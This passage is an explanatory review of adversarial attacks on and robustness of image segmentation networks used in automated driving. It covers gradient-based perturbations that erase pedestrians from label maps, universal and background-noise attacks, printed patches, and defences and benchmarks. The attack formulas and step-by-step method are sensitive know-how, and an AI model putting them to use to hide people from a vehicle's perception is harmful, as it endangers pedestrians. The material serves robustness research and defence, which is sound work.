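The attack needs a target label map, which is the output the attacker wants the network to produce. Fischer and colleagues made theirs by taking the network's output for the unaltered photograph and giving every "person" pixel the class of the nearest non-person pixel. A pedestrian's legs might become road and the torso a building. All other pixels kept their class, so the target looks like the same street without people.

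Let *x* be the photograph, ξ the noise, *f* the network and *y** the target map. The attack has to

minimise J(f(x + ξ), y*), subject to |ξ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

*J* is the loss normally used in training, which is low when the network gives the target classes a high probability. The limit ε restricts how far each red, green or blue value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change. The program starts without noise and repeats one step:

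ξ ← clip(ξ − sign(∇J), −ε, ε)

At each step, the attack uses the gradient of the loss to find which direction each pixel value must move to lower the loss. It changes the value by 1 in that direction and keeps the total change within the limit ε. With ε = 10, the attack takes about 12 steps. A value of 120 that falls at every step would end at 108, but the limit holds it at 110. Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust a network's weights, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the photograph. The attacker needs access to the network to compute the gradient.

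Fischer and colleagues measured the attack's success with two percentages: the share of "person" pixels that changed to another class, and the share of all other pixels that kept their class. Suppose the network labels 1,000 pixels as person and 99,000 as something else. If 120 person pixels keep their label after the attack and 2,000 of the other pixels change theirs, the attack has hidden 88% of the person pixels and preserved about 98% of the others.

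With ε at about 10, the attack hid over 85% of person pixels on average and preserved over 97% of the background. The network was an early design, FCN-8, with an IoU of only 55.5%. Both percentages are relative to the network's output before the attack, so a pedestrian it had already missed doesn't count. Because they are based on pixels, they also don't measure how many pedestrians vanished completely.

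### One perturbation for many photographs

An attacker who has to compute new noise for every camera frame needs a fast computer connected to the car. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, the same four researchers (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) instead computed a single noise pattern that hides pedestrians in photographs that were not used to make it. They used the same kind of step, but averaged the slope over 1,700 Cityscapes training images with pedestrians.

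Pedestrians cover so few pixels that hiding them barely improves the ordinary loss. Metzen and colleagues therefore gave person pixels a weight of ω and all other pixels 1 − ω. With ω = 0.9999, one person pixel counts as much as 9,999 others. On the validation images, this weighting hid 92% of person pixels instead of 41%, but preserved 86% of the background instead of 96%.

They also built the pattern from a repeated square of 512 × 512 pixels, so that it had fewer values to fit to the training images. The table gives the results on photographs that the program had not used:

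| Largest change per pixel value | Person pixels hidden | Background preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 87% |

Although the noise preserves 86% of the background, it changes the labels of about 15 background pixels for every person pixel it hides if pedestrians cover 1% of the image. Metzen and colleagues concede that a person who looked closely at the patchy label map would probably become suspicious. Noise made for a single photograph hid pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly.

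The pattern also worked on CamVid, another set of street scenes, where it hid 84.5% of person pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. Metzen and colleagues then attacked a newer network, PSPNet, with a second pattern, which they had designed to make FCN-8 output the same street scene for every photograph. It lowered PSPNet's IoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output matched the intended scene with an IoU of only 9.5%, so the attacker couldn't control what PSPNet produced. They didn't report whether the pedestrian-hiding pattern works on PSPNet.

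### Noise on the background, errors on the objects

In these attacks, noise can cover both the pedestrian and the street. When Fischer and colleagues kept only the noise on the people, it could still hide most person pixels, which suggests that this part of the noise matters most. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) instead left people and vehicles untouched and changed only static background such as road, buildings and trees.

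Their attack uses two masks that don't overlap. *M* marks the pixels that may change and *F* the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change. The program minimises

sum over F of J(target class) + sum over all other pixels of J(original class)

while adding noise only inside *M*. The target class is again the nearest background class. Pixels outside *F* kept their labels more than 98% of the time.

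Nakka and Salzmann also kept the noise a minimum distance from every moving object. Their images were 1024 × 512 pixels. If the focal length at this size is 1,000 pixels, 100 pixels correspond to 2.5 m at a distance of 25 m. The table gives the share of pixels on people and vehicles that took the target class. The attack stopped once this share reached 90%, so 90% is effectively the maximum.

| Network | Ordinary mIoU | No minimum distance | At least 50 pixels | At least 100 pixels | At least 150 pixels |
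|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66% | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 64% | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 67% | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73% | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 72% | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | 34% | 89% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

The cause is how far information travels inside a network. In FCN, a pixel's label depends mainly on a limited area around that pixel, so noise outside that area has almost no effect. PSPNet averages its features over large parts of the image and adds the averages to the features at every position. PSANet connects each position to all the others, and DANet uses a weighted sum over all positions.

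Suppose a network averages one feature over 1,000 positions, and noise on a distant wall raises it by 2 at 50 of them. The average rises by 0.1, and this change reaches every position, including the pedestrian's. A change of 0.1 in one feature may be harmless, but the attacker can push hundreds of features at once in whichever direction favours "road".

The comparison between FCN, PSPNet and PSANet is good evidence for this explanation because all three use the same type of backbone, ResNet-50. Nakka and Salzmann also conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks, but their results only partly support this. DANet is barely more accurate than FCN but far more vulnerable, and U-Net, which they trained themselves, is by far the least accurate but as vulnerable as PSANet at 150 pixels. Wide context seems to create the risk, whether or not it makes the network more accurate.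 HANet, which averages features along each image row, might therefore be vulnerable too, but Nakka and Salzmann did not test it.

The noise in the distance test was also much stronger than in the earlier attacks. When the noise had to stay at least 50 pixels away from the object, the largest change to a pixel value was typically between a quarter and a half of the full brightness range, at least six times the limit of 10 that Metzen and colleagues mostly used. Without a minimum distance, noise of about 1% of the range changed the labels of 85% of the object pixels for PSPNet and PSANet, compared with 29% for FCN. In a version of the distance test with much less noise overall, PSANet still lost 66% of the object pixels at a minimum distance of 100 pixels, while PSPNet lost 23%.

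An attacker doesn't need the whole background either. Nakka and Salzmann had a program select the most effective rectangles and limited the noise to 5% of the static area. This changed 44% of the object pixels for PSANet, 21% for PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% for DRN and 1% for FCN. (Tests of regional robustness also confine noise to part of the image, and some attack the same region repeatedly.)

These figures are weak evidence about distant pedestrians. The team used only 150 photographs, all with vehicles covering at least 8% of the image, and combined people and vehicles in one score. They left out scenes with small moving objects because such objects lie close to their surroundings. Background noise is therefore likely to affect these objects even in a network like FCN, so a small pedestrian could be an easier target than the table suggests.

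### Do networks trained on attacks resist them?

The usual defence is adversarial training. During each training step, the program computes noise that harms the current network, adds it to the images and trains the network to label them correctly anyway. Formally, it looks for weights θ that

minimise the average over the training images of [max J(f(x + ξ; θ), y), over all |ξ| ≤ ε]

where *y* is now the true label map. The inner maximum is too expensive to find exactly, so training relies on a short attack of a few steps. A network can learn to resist this short attack and still fail against a longer or different one.

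Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found that this had happened to several published networks. They attacked every image in ten ways, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and kept the most damaging result. The table shows results for PSPNet on Cityscapes. DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT are published methods that train on equal parts adversarial and ordinary images. For the last two rows, Halmosi and colleagues trained only on adversarial images.

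| Training | Pixel accuracy, ordinary | Pixel accuracy, attacked | mIoU, ordinary | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 93.1% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 0.0% |
| DDC-AT | 92.8% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 0.0% |
| SegPGD-AT | 91.8% | 0.0% | 59.7% | 0.0% |
| PGD, adversarial images only | 83.8% | 51.5% | 32.7% | 16.4% |
| SegPGD, adversarial images only | 83.3% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 20.3% |

Earlier evaluations credited the mixed training methods with some robustness, but the networks have none against the stronger attacks. Training only on adversarial images helps, but it halves the mIoU on ordinary photographs. A carmaker using this method would accept many more everyday errors in exchange for partial protection against an attacker.

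Pixel accuracy makes this trade-off look much better than it is. Under attack, the network in the last row still labels 69.8% of pixels correctly, but its mIoU is 20.3%. A network that segmented four of the 19 Cityscapes classes perfectly and none of the others would have an mIoU of 21%. If those four were road, buildings, trees and sky, it would have high pixel accuracy but miss every pedestrian.

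### Small objects disappear first

Even mIoU can hide which objects an attack removes, because it usually pools the pixels of all images. Halmosi and colleagues therefore also computed a score for each image and averaged the scores.

Suppose ten photographs each show one pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian is close and covers 20,000 pixels, while in each of the other nine the pedestrian covers 400. If an attack erases the nine small pedestrians and leaves the large one intact, the pooled IoU is 20,000/23,600 = 0.85, while the image-wise IoU is 0.10.

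A similar gap appeared in the study's most robust networks, which another team had trained on everyday photographs from the PASCAL collection. Under attack, the smaller network's pooled mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8%, and its image-wise mIoU from 74.1% to 13.2%. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that such networks learn to preserve accuracy on large objects at the expense of small ones. Their label maps fit this explanation, since the attacks erase small birds completely but leave much of a large bird.

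The evidence for a size effect is fairly good but indirect, because it rests on the gap between two averages and on example images. Halmosi and colleagues did not count erased objects by size. The gap also doesn't appear in their Cityscapes results, where the network in the last row of the table has a slightly higher image-wise mIoU (22.7%) than pooled mIoU (20.3%) under attack. These scores don't establish that distant pedestrians are also the first to disappear from a street scene, though they may well be. A tester could check this by grouping pedestrians by height in pixels and counting how many in each group lose all their pixels.

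*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compiles published results for adversarially trained networks, including a UPerNet whose mIoU falls from 75.2% to 34.6% under a strong set of attacks. It concludes that such training can increase robustness somewhat but that a significant gap remains. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains on a new attack that starts with pixels the network labels with low confidence and spreads to those it labels more confidently. It reports better robustness than earlier methods, but an overall gain could come entirely from large objects, so it doesn't show whether the training protects pedestrians.

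*SegPAR* (2026) reports results by class, but to evaluate an attack rather than a defence. Its attack changes only a few pixels and uses the network's decisions, not its weights. The IoU for people, riders, traffic lights and traffic signs dropped sharply within about 200 queries to the network, much sooner than with an earlier attack of the same type. In a separate test, adversarial training helped substantially on Cityscapes but less on lower-resolution images. The suggested reason is that larger images give the attack more pixels to search. If so, part of the apparent robustness comes from the difficulty of the search, and a better search could remove that part.

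Most of the detailed results above are also about convolutional networks. Transformers have since become the mainstream choice for segmentation in automated driving, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes their robustness as an open problem.

### From a digital patch to a printed poster

Someone beside the road can't change individual pixels in a car's camera image, but could put up a poster printed with an adversarial patch. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, compared such patches in edited photographs, in the CARLA driving simulator and on a real street. To make a patch work from different viewpoints, they optimised it over random changes in size, position and noise.

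In Cityscapes photographs, a patch covering 8.6% of the image lowered BiSeNet's mIoU to 0.19, compared with 0.54 for a patch of random colours. PSPNet's mIoU fell from 0.67 to 0.01. In the simulator, patches designed for the particular street and placed on a 3.75 × 7.5 m billboard lowered mIoU by only 0.02 to 0.13 compared with a random patch. On the real street, a printed 1 × 2 m poster changed only the labels around it, and the effect weakened with distance from the camera.

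Nesti and colleagues conclude that the practical relevance of these attacks is questionable. Their results support this for the networks they tried, but they left PSPNet, the network most affected by the digital patch, out of the simulator tests because it was too slow for their purposes. The outdoor test used only one network and one poster design. A pedestrian standing right beside such a poster could still be at risk.

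### Checking whether overlapping crops agree

A car could also try to detect an attack and treat the affected frame as unreliable. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, cut pairs of overlapping squares out of the image, run the network on each square and compare the labels where the squares overlap. The labels mostly agree in an ordinary photograph but differ in an attacked one, because cropping removes some of the noise that produced the false labels.

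With at least five pairs of squares, this check separated attacked from ordinary Cityscapes images almost perfectly. It still did so when the attacker knew about the check and also optimised the noise on random squares. But these attacks replaced the entire street with a cartoon cat or a single colour, which is much easier to notice than one missing pedestrian.

Nakka and Salzmann repeated the check on their own attacks, measuring it by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The check scored 0.89 to 1.00 when the noise and the false labels covered the whole image, but only 0.50 to 0.61 when noise on the background changed the labels of moving objects. In the second case, the labels predicted for overlapping squares match almost everywhere because the attack leaves most of them unchanged.

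Their own detector, which looks for unusual features inside the network, scored 0.87 to 1.00 on the same local attacks. But they had trained it on attacked images, an advantage it wouldn't have in a car facing an unfamiliar attack.

### Erasing a pedestrian and moving one

A successful pixel attack proves that a harmful change exists within the limit ε, but it doesn't show how likely that change is. Without an attacker, it is very unlikely. Metzen and colleagues note that networks are relatively robust to random noise. Xiao and colleagues found that noise computed for one network rarely produced the intended labels in another, even when the two differed only in their random starting weights.

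VASS also searches for failures, but it moves the pedestrian to create spatial adversarial examples that could occur on a real road. A person in the lane 50 m ahead is an ordinary event that any car with the same network may encounter, so the weakness VASS finds can cause accidents without an attacker.

Pixel attack results can't replace a test of object position and size. In the study by Halmosi and colleagues, the ordinary versions of PSPNet and DeepLabv3 both scored 0% on Cityscapes under attack, so the scores can't show which is better at finding a pedestrian in an unusual place. A network that resists noise won't necessarily handle unusual placement well either. The networks trained only on adversarial images resisted noise best, but their low mIoU on ordinary photographs gives little reason to expect them to find more pedestrians in the lane. Halmosi and colleagues didn't test this,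 since they did not move or resize any objects.

A tester could still use the attack by Fischer and colleagues to measure the smallest ε that hides the same pedestrian at each placement. If hiding the pedestrian takes an ε of 6 on the pavement but only 2 at the same distance in the lane, the network detects the pedestrian in both places without the attack but has less margin in the lane. With an IoU threshold alone, the two placements would be rated equally safe.

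## Corrupting one region of the image: a benchmark of 14 models

Low sun can wash out one part of a camera image and leave the rest clear. In *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025) tested how well 14 segmentation models cope with such partial damage on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They use "spatial robustness" to mean robustness when noise, snow or an attack changes one region of the image while every object stays where it was.

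A mask *M* has a 1 for each pixel to be damaged and a 0 for every other pixel. If *x* is the photograph and c(x) is the same photograph with the corruption applied everywhere, the test image is

x' = c(x) × M + x × (1 − M)

Each pixel therefore comes from the corrupted version where the mask is 1 and from the original where it is 0. The score is a weighted accuracy, averaged over all images and types of corruption:

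A = sum over all pixels of P(i) × [1 if the label of pixel i is correct, otherwise 0]

The weight P(i), called the spatial importance function, sets how much each pixel counts. For accuracy inside the damaged region, P(i) is 1/*S* for each of the region's *S* pixels and 0 elsewhere. For accuracy outside the region, P(i) is 0 inside it and one divided by the number of undamaged pixels elsewhere. The first score measures how well a network can still label damaged pixels, perhaps with help from the undamaged ones. The second measures how much the damage affects the labeling of undamaged pixels.

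Suppose noise covers the left column of an image of 4 × 4 pixels. Each cell gives the true class and whether the network labels the pixel correctly:

| Corrupted | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| building, wrong | building, wrong | building, correct | building, correct |
| building, wrong | building, correct | person, wrong | building, correct |
| road, wrong | road, correct | person, wrong | road, correct |
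| road, correct | road, correct | road, correct | road, correct |

The accuracy is 1/4 = 0.25 inside the damaged region and 9/12 = 0.75 outside. The relative corruption error is the share of the original accuracy that is lost. If the network labelled all four left-hand pixels and 11 of the other 12 correctly before the noise was added, this error is (1 − 0.25) / 1 = 0.75 inside and (0.917 − 0.75) / 0.917 = 0.18 outside.

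The two pixels that the model newly misclassifies outside the corrupted region make up the entire pedestrian, but the score would be the same if they were road. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues report no separate results for pedestrians. A tester could calculate them with the same formula by setting P(i) to 1/n for the *n* pedestrian pixels outside the corrupted region and to 0 elsewhere. In the example, that score would be 0.

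### Noise, snow and brightness on half the image

Two of the models, SegFormer-B0 and SegFormer-B1, are transformers, which can relate every part of an image to every other part. The other 12 are mainly convolutional: three versions each of BiSeNet and PIDNet, two each of DDRNet and DeepLabV3, and one each of ICNet and PSPNet.

For the natural corruptions, the program cuts the image into patches of 256 × 256 pixels and damages each with probability *r*, set to 0.5 in the main test. On average, this damages half of the image, but the share varies. An image of 1024 × 512 pixels, a common reduced size, has only eight patches, and the program damages exactly four of them in 27% of cases. To reduce the effect of this variation, the team averaged five runs and used the same random seeds for every model.

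The user also chooses the type of corruption and one of five severity levels. The types come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificial image faults. The table shows the accuracy in per cent at the highest severity, with half of the image damaged:

| Corruption and region scored | SegFormer-B0 | SegFormer-B1 | Average of the 12 convolutional models | Best convolutional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
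| None | 79.3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 83.2 |
| Brightness, inside | 62.0 | 66.0 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| Brightness, outside | 75.7 | 78.6 | 68.6 | 74.1 |
| Snow, inside | 19.6 | 21.1 | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| Snow, outside | 69.9 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 68.2 |
| Gaussian noise, inside | 34.8 | 42.2 | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| Gaussian noise, outside | 73.0 | 77.7 | 58.2 | 70.7 |

The two families are about equally accurate on clean images, which makes their losses under corruption easier to compare. The transformers' advantage is clearest outside the damaged region. With Gaussian noise on half of the image, SegFormer-B1 loses about 3 points on the untouched half, while DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone loses more than 22 (from 80.6% to 58.1%). The transformers have no advantage in the area covered by the snow.

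When medium-severity snow covered a small part of the image, both DeepLabV3 models did about as well as the SegFormers, but they fell behind as the snow covered more. With Gaussian noise, the SegFormers were ahead even when the corrupted area was small.

It isn't quite clear what the percentages measure. The formula is for pixel accuracy, but the clean column is headed "MAcc", which usually stands for accuracy averaged over classes. The ordinary PSPNet also scores only 81.6% here, whereas the one Halmosi and colleagues tested labelled 93% of Cityscapes pixels correctly. If the scores are class averages, a network that missed every pedestrian would lose about 5 points, compared with roughly 1 point if they are pixel accuracy.

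### Why a single attack understates the weakness

Each attack damages a single square, normally in the centre of the image. The program computes noise for the square that makes the network mislabel as many pixels as possible. Almost any network fails inside the square, so only the accuracy outside it is informative.

One pattern of noise usually can't make a model mislabel all of these pixels at once, because a change that makes it mislabel sky may have no effect on cars. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues demonstrated this by aiming separate attacks at road, sky and cars in the same photograph, and each produced different errors. An attack on all classes together gave almost the same result as the attack on road, possibly because road had the most pixels. When a test attacks all classes together, the model could still label a pedestrian correctly just because the image contains so many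 road pixels to attack.

Their multi-attack procedure corrects for this:

1. List every pixel that the network labels correctly in the clean photograph.
2. Compute noise inside the square that raises the network's loss on the listed pixels.
3. Remove every pixel that the network now labels wrongly.
4. Return to the clean photograph and attack again, aiming only at the pixels still on the list.

The score is the share of untouched pixels still on the list after the last run. Suppose there are ten untouched pixels, six of road, three of building and one of a pedestrian, and the network labels all of them correctly at first. The first attack makes the network mislabel the six road pixels, so the accuracy is 0.4 and the pedestrian looks safe. The second attack targets the other four pixels and makes the network mislabel the three building pixels, which lowers the accuracy to 0.1. The third targets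 only the pedestrian pixel and succeeds, so the final accuracy is 0.

However, no single image produces all ten errors. The score shows that for each pixel, some noise in the square fools the network. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues say that it doesn't describe the output for any one attacked image. An accuracy of 0.05 in this test therefore doesn't mean that a car would mislabel 95% of the street in one frame.

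For the SegFormers, going from one attack to five raised the relative error outside a 200 × 200 square from about 0.6 to about 0.95. Some of that increase could come from the extra computation, since five attacks of 50 steps take as many steps as one attack of 250, and the study doesn't compare the two. It did find that more steps per attack raised the error further, so the published scores are not the worst case.

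The table shows the accuracy outside the square for six of the ten models in this test, after three attacks of 50 steps. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255.

| Model | No attack | 100 × 100 square | 200 × 200 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| PSPNet | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
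| BiSeNet, ResNet-101 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The small square reverses the order from the noise test. SegFormer-B1, the best model under Gaussian noise, loses about two thirds of its accuracy, while DeepLabV3 loses about a fifth. With the larger square, however, PSPNet, a convolutional network, does as badly as the transformers.

### Is global attention the cause?

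Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute both results to global attention. In a transformer, the new feature at position *i* is a weighted average over all positions *j*:

new feature(i) = sum over j of a(i, j) × v(j)

Here v(j) is the information from position *j*, and the weights a(i, j), which add up to 1, depend on the content of both positions. A transformer can therefore give damaged areas little weight and rely on clean ones, but an attacker can try to make the damaged area receive as much weight as possible.

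Suppose 10 of 100 positions are damaged. In a plain average, they contribute 10% of the result. If each gets a fifth of the weight of a clean position, their share falls to 2/92, or about 2%. If an attacker raises each one's weight to 20 times that of a clean position, their share rises to 200/290, or about 69%. The same mechanism could protect against random noise and also make the network easier to attack.

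The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The study doesn't report attention weights or compare networks that differ only in their attention. Its pretrained models differ in architecture, size and possibly training. Both transformers are from the same family and are the two smallest of its six sizes.

The result for PSPNet, which averages over large areas, suggests that wide context matters more than whether a network is a transformer. This fits what Nakka and Salzmann found with their attacks from the background.

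Larger models also seem to be more robust. SegFormer-B1 does better than B0 in every row of the natural-corruption table. BiSeNet keeps 70.7% outside the noisy region with ResNet-101, compared with 62.4% with the smaller ResNet-18. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that SegFormers with large backbones had some robustness to attacks that limit the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel, so the figures for B0 and B1 may understate the robustness of larger transformers.

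Training data can change the results even when the architecture stays the same. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trained DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer models on Cityscapes images repainted in other styles. Almost all of them resisted a one-step attack better than the same models trained on the original images. A stronger attack might remove the benefit, as it did for several networks in the study by Halmosi and colleagues. Researchers would have to train the same network with and without attention, on the same data and at several sizes, to isolate attention's effect.

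### The noise moves, but the pedestrian doesn't

In one experiment, the team moved the attacked square from the centre of the image to the bottom-left corner. The relative error fell by about 0.06 for PSPNet and 0.05 for BiSeNet with ResNet-101, but hardly at all for the SegFormers. An attack in the corner could therefore harm a SegFormer almost as much as one in the centre.

Only this part of the benchmark deliberately varies a position, that of the noise. No pedestrian moves or changes size, so the benchmark can show that a network is sensitive to damage elsewhere in the image, but not whether it would find a pedestrian who steps off the pavement. A noisy background also differs from an unfamiliar one, because noise removes information about the surroundings, whereas a clean stretch of lane provides information that favours "road". A network that learned to ignore the noise could therefore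 still be misled by the lane.

The mask could help to separate these causes in a test that does move objects. A tester could paste a pedestrian on the pavement and in the lane, then apply noise to everything except the pedestrian. Suppose the IoU falls from 0.80 to 0.65 on the pavement but rises from 0.40 to 0.60 in the lane. The clean lane was then probably part of the problem, because adding noise to the surroundings made the pedestrian easier to segment there. If the IoU fell by the same amount in both places, the pedestrian's size or the pasting would be a more likely cause.

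### Combining two networks

As a repair, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of two networks:

g = γ × f₁ + (1 − γ) × f₂

Each of the eight pairs combines a convolutional network, *f*₁ (one of the two DeepLabV3 models, BiSeNet with ResNet-101, or DDRNet23), with a SegFormer, *f*₂ (B0 or B1). They measured the error under Gaussian noise relative to the SegFormer and the error under attack relative to the convolutional network. A perfect combination would match the better network against each threat.

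They single out γ = 0.4, where the ensemble (the two networks combined) kept most of the convolutional network's resistance to attacks and had a much lower error under noise. The effect was clearest with DeepLabV3. With a well-chosen γ, the ensemble was also slightly more accurate on clean images than either network alone. The results are plotted as curves without stated values, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

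The study also contradicts itself about what γ means. In the formula, a larger γ gives the convolutional network more influence. But the study reports that raising γ makes the ensemble more robust to noise and more vulnerable to attack, which would happen if γ were the SegFormer's weight. The reported benefits at 0.4 also fit that reading better, so a developer who wants to copy the result should try both readings.

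An invented example with two classes shows why the weights matter. Under noise, the convolutional network gives a pedestrian's pixel a 35% probability of being a person, and the SegFormer gives it 80%. Under attack, the convolutional network gives it 85% and the SegFormer 1%. If the SegFormer has a weight of 0.4, the ensemble's probability is 53% under noise and 51% under attack, so it classifies the pixel correctly in both cases. If the SegFormer has a weight of 0.6, the probability is 62% under noise but 35% under attack, so the attack succeeds.

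Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues do not report how much computation or time the ensembles need. Both networks have to process every frame, so the computation is roughly the sum of the two. If they take 20 and 30 milliseconds and run one after the other, the result arrives after 50 milliseconds, which is 20 later than with the slower network alone. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.3 m in that extra time. Running the networks in parallel avoids most of the delay but needs more hardware.

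The ensembles meet the hardest of the four checks of a repair, because the team computed new attacks on each combined model instead of reusing old ones. But the curves come from the same validation images used to choose which networks to pair, and the only natural corruption in this test was Gaussian noise. The test also lacks a control that pairs two convolutional networks or two SegFormers. Averaging any two networks might help somewhat, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining different architectures.

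Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues suggest that future work include regional damage in training, using methods such as Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, and CutMix, which replaces part of it with a piece of another. Yin and colleagues found that these two methods did little to make models robust to changes in an object's appearance, such as its colour or material. The methods may still help with damaged regions, which resemble the areas Cutout blanks out.

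### Corrupting the whole image

Tests that corrupt the entire image are older and much larger. Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, applied 19 kinds of corruption to three datasets, including Cityscapes, and produced almost 400,000 test images. They used corruptions from ImageNet-C and added more realistic ones, such as camera noise that is stronger in dark areas and lens blur that increases towards the edge of the frame.

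Unlike the regional benchmark, their study also changed one part of a network at a time and retrained it on clean images, with more than 100 training runs in total. The table gives the mIoU in per cent on Cityscapes, averaged over severity levels (the three lowest for noise). The first four rows are versions of DeepLabV3+ with the same Xception-71 backbone:

| Network | Clean | Lens blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | JPEG compression |
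|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 78.6 | 76.4 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 40.2 |
| Without atrous convolutions | 77.9 | 76.1 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 40.7 |
| With global average pooling | 78.6 | 77.8 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 40.6 |
| With Dense Prediction Cell | 78.8 | 76.9 | 7.3 | 14.4 | 32.0 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 76.9 | 11.0 | 8.4 | 21.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 80.3 | 5.5 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

The Dense Prediction Cell, a module that an automatic search selected for its accuracy on clean images, raised the clean score by 0.2 points but halved the score under noise. Kamann and Rother suggest that the search overfitted to clean data. GSCNN, the most accurate network on clean images, was the worst of the six under noise. Among DeepLabV3+ models with different backbones, however, robustness usually rose with clean accuracy.

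To compare models, they divide one model's errors by those of a reference model:

corruption degradation = sum of (1 − mIoU) for the model / sum of (1 − mIoU) for the reference

Both sums run over the severity levels. For Gaussian noise, the version with the Dense Prediction Cell has a value of 92.7/85.1, or 109%, so its errors are 9% larger than those of the reference version.

Two of the changes bear on whether wide context helps. Atrous convolutions have gaps between the points they sample, so each filter covers a larger area. Removing them lowered the mIoU under Gaussian noise from 14.9% to 7.7%, which suggests that a wider view helps. But adding global average pooling, which supplies an average over the whole image, also lowered the mIoU, to 9.7%. A plain average can't give noisy positions less weight, and here the noise covered the whole image. On the simpler PASCAL photographs, the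 same pooling increased robustness overall. The effect of wide context therefore depends on the network and the data.

Kamann and Rother don't give scores for pedestrians either, but they report that under blur, errors increased especially for distant objects, and on Cityscapes the networks overlooked people or confused them with similar classes such as riders. Lens blur lowered the mIoU of most networks by only about 2 points, so mIoU can barely change even when a network misses distant pedestrians.

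*SemSegBench & DetecBench* is a successor with 76 segmentation models, four datasets, 15 corruptions and three attacks. It scores each model by its worst mIoU over all corruptions instead of the average, and models with transformer backbones did significantly better. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) also found transformers more robust to corrupted images, and a network's mIoU on clean images was again a strong indicator of its robustness. These tests don't clearly separate transformers from convolutional networks, though. InternImage, which generalised best in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, is built from convolutions with adjustable sampling points, although that benchmark groups it with the transformers.

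The whole-image attacks did not reproduce the transformers' particular weakness. When each pixel value could change by up to 8 out of 255, almost all models failed completely, so these attacks couldn't rank them. The evidence for the reversal between the two families therefore comes from attacks confined to a small square, where it matters how far a network spreads information.

All of these corruptions are artificial. Unlike the artificial snow, real snow also covers the road and hides kerbs. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* concludes that artificial corruptions can stand in for real changes in conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), which extends Kamann and Rother's work to newer architectures, lists adding corruptions that account for scene depth as future work. Agreement between overall scores under artificial and real conditions would help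 rank models, but it wouldn't show that artificial snow hides the same pedestrians as real snow.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) presents a repair that raised mIoU by 2.3% to 6.3% on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images. It also improved most of the networks tested on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in bad conditions, by up to 3.8%. The gains on real photographs are good evidence that the method does more than adapt networks to artificial noise. But they are averages over whole images and all classes, so they could come mostly from road, buildings and sky.
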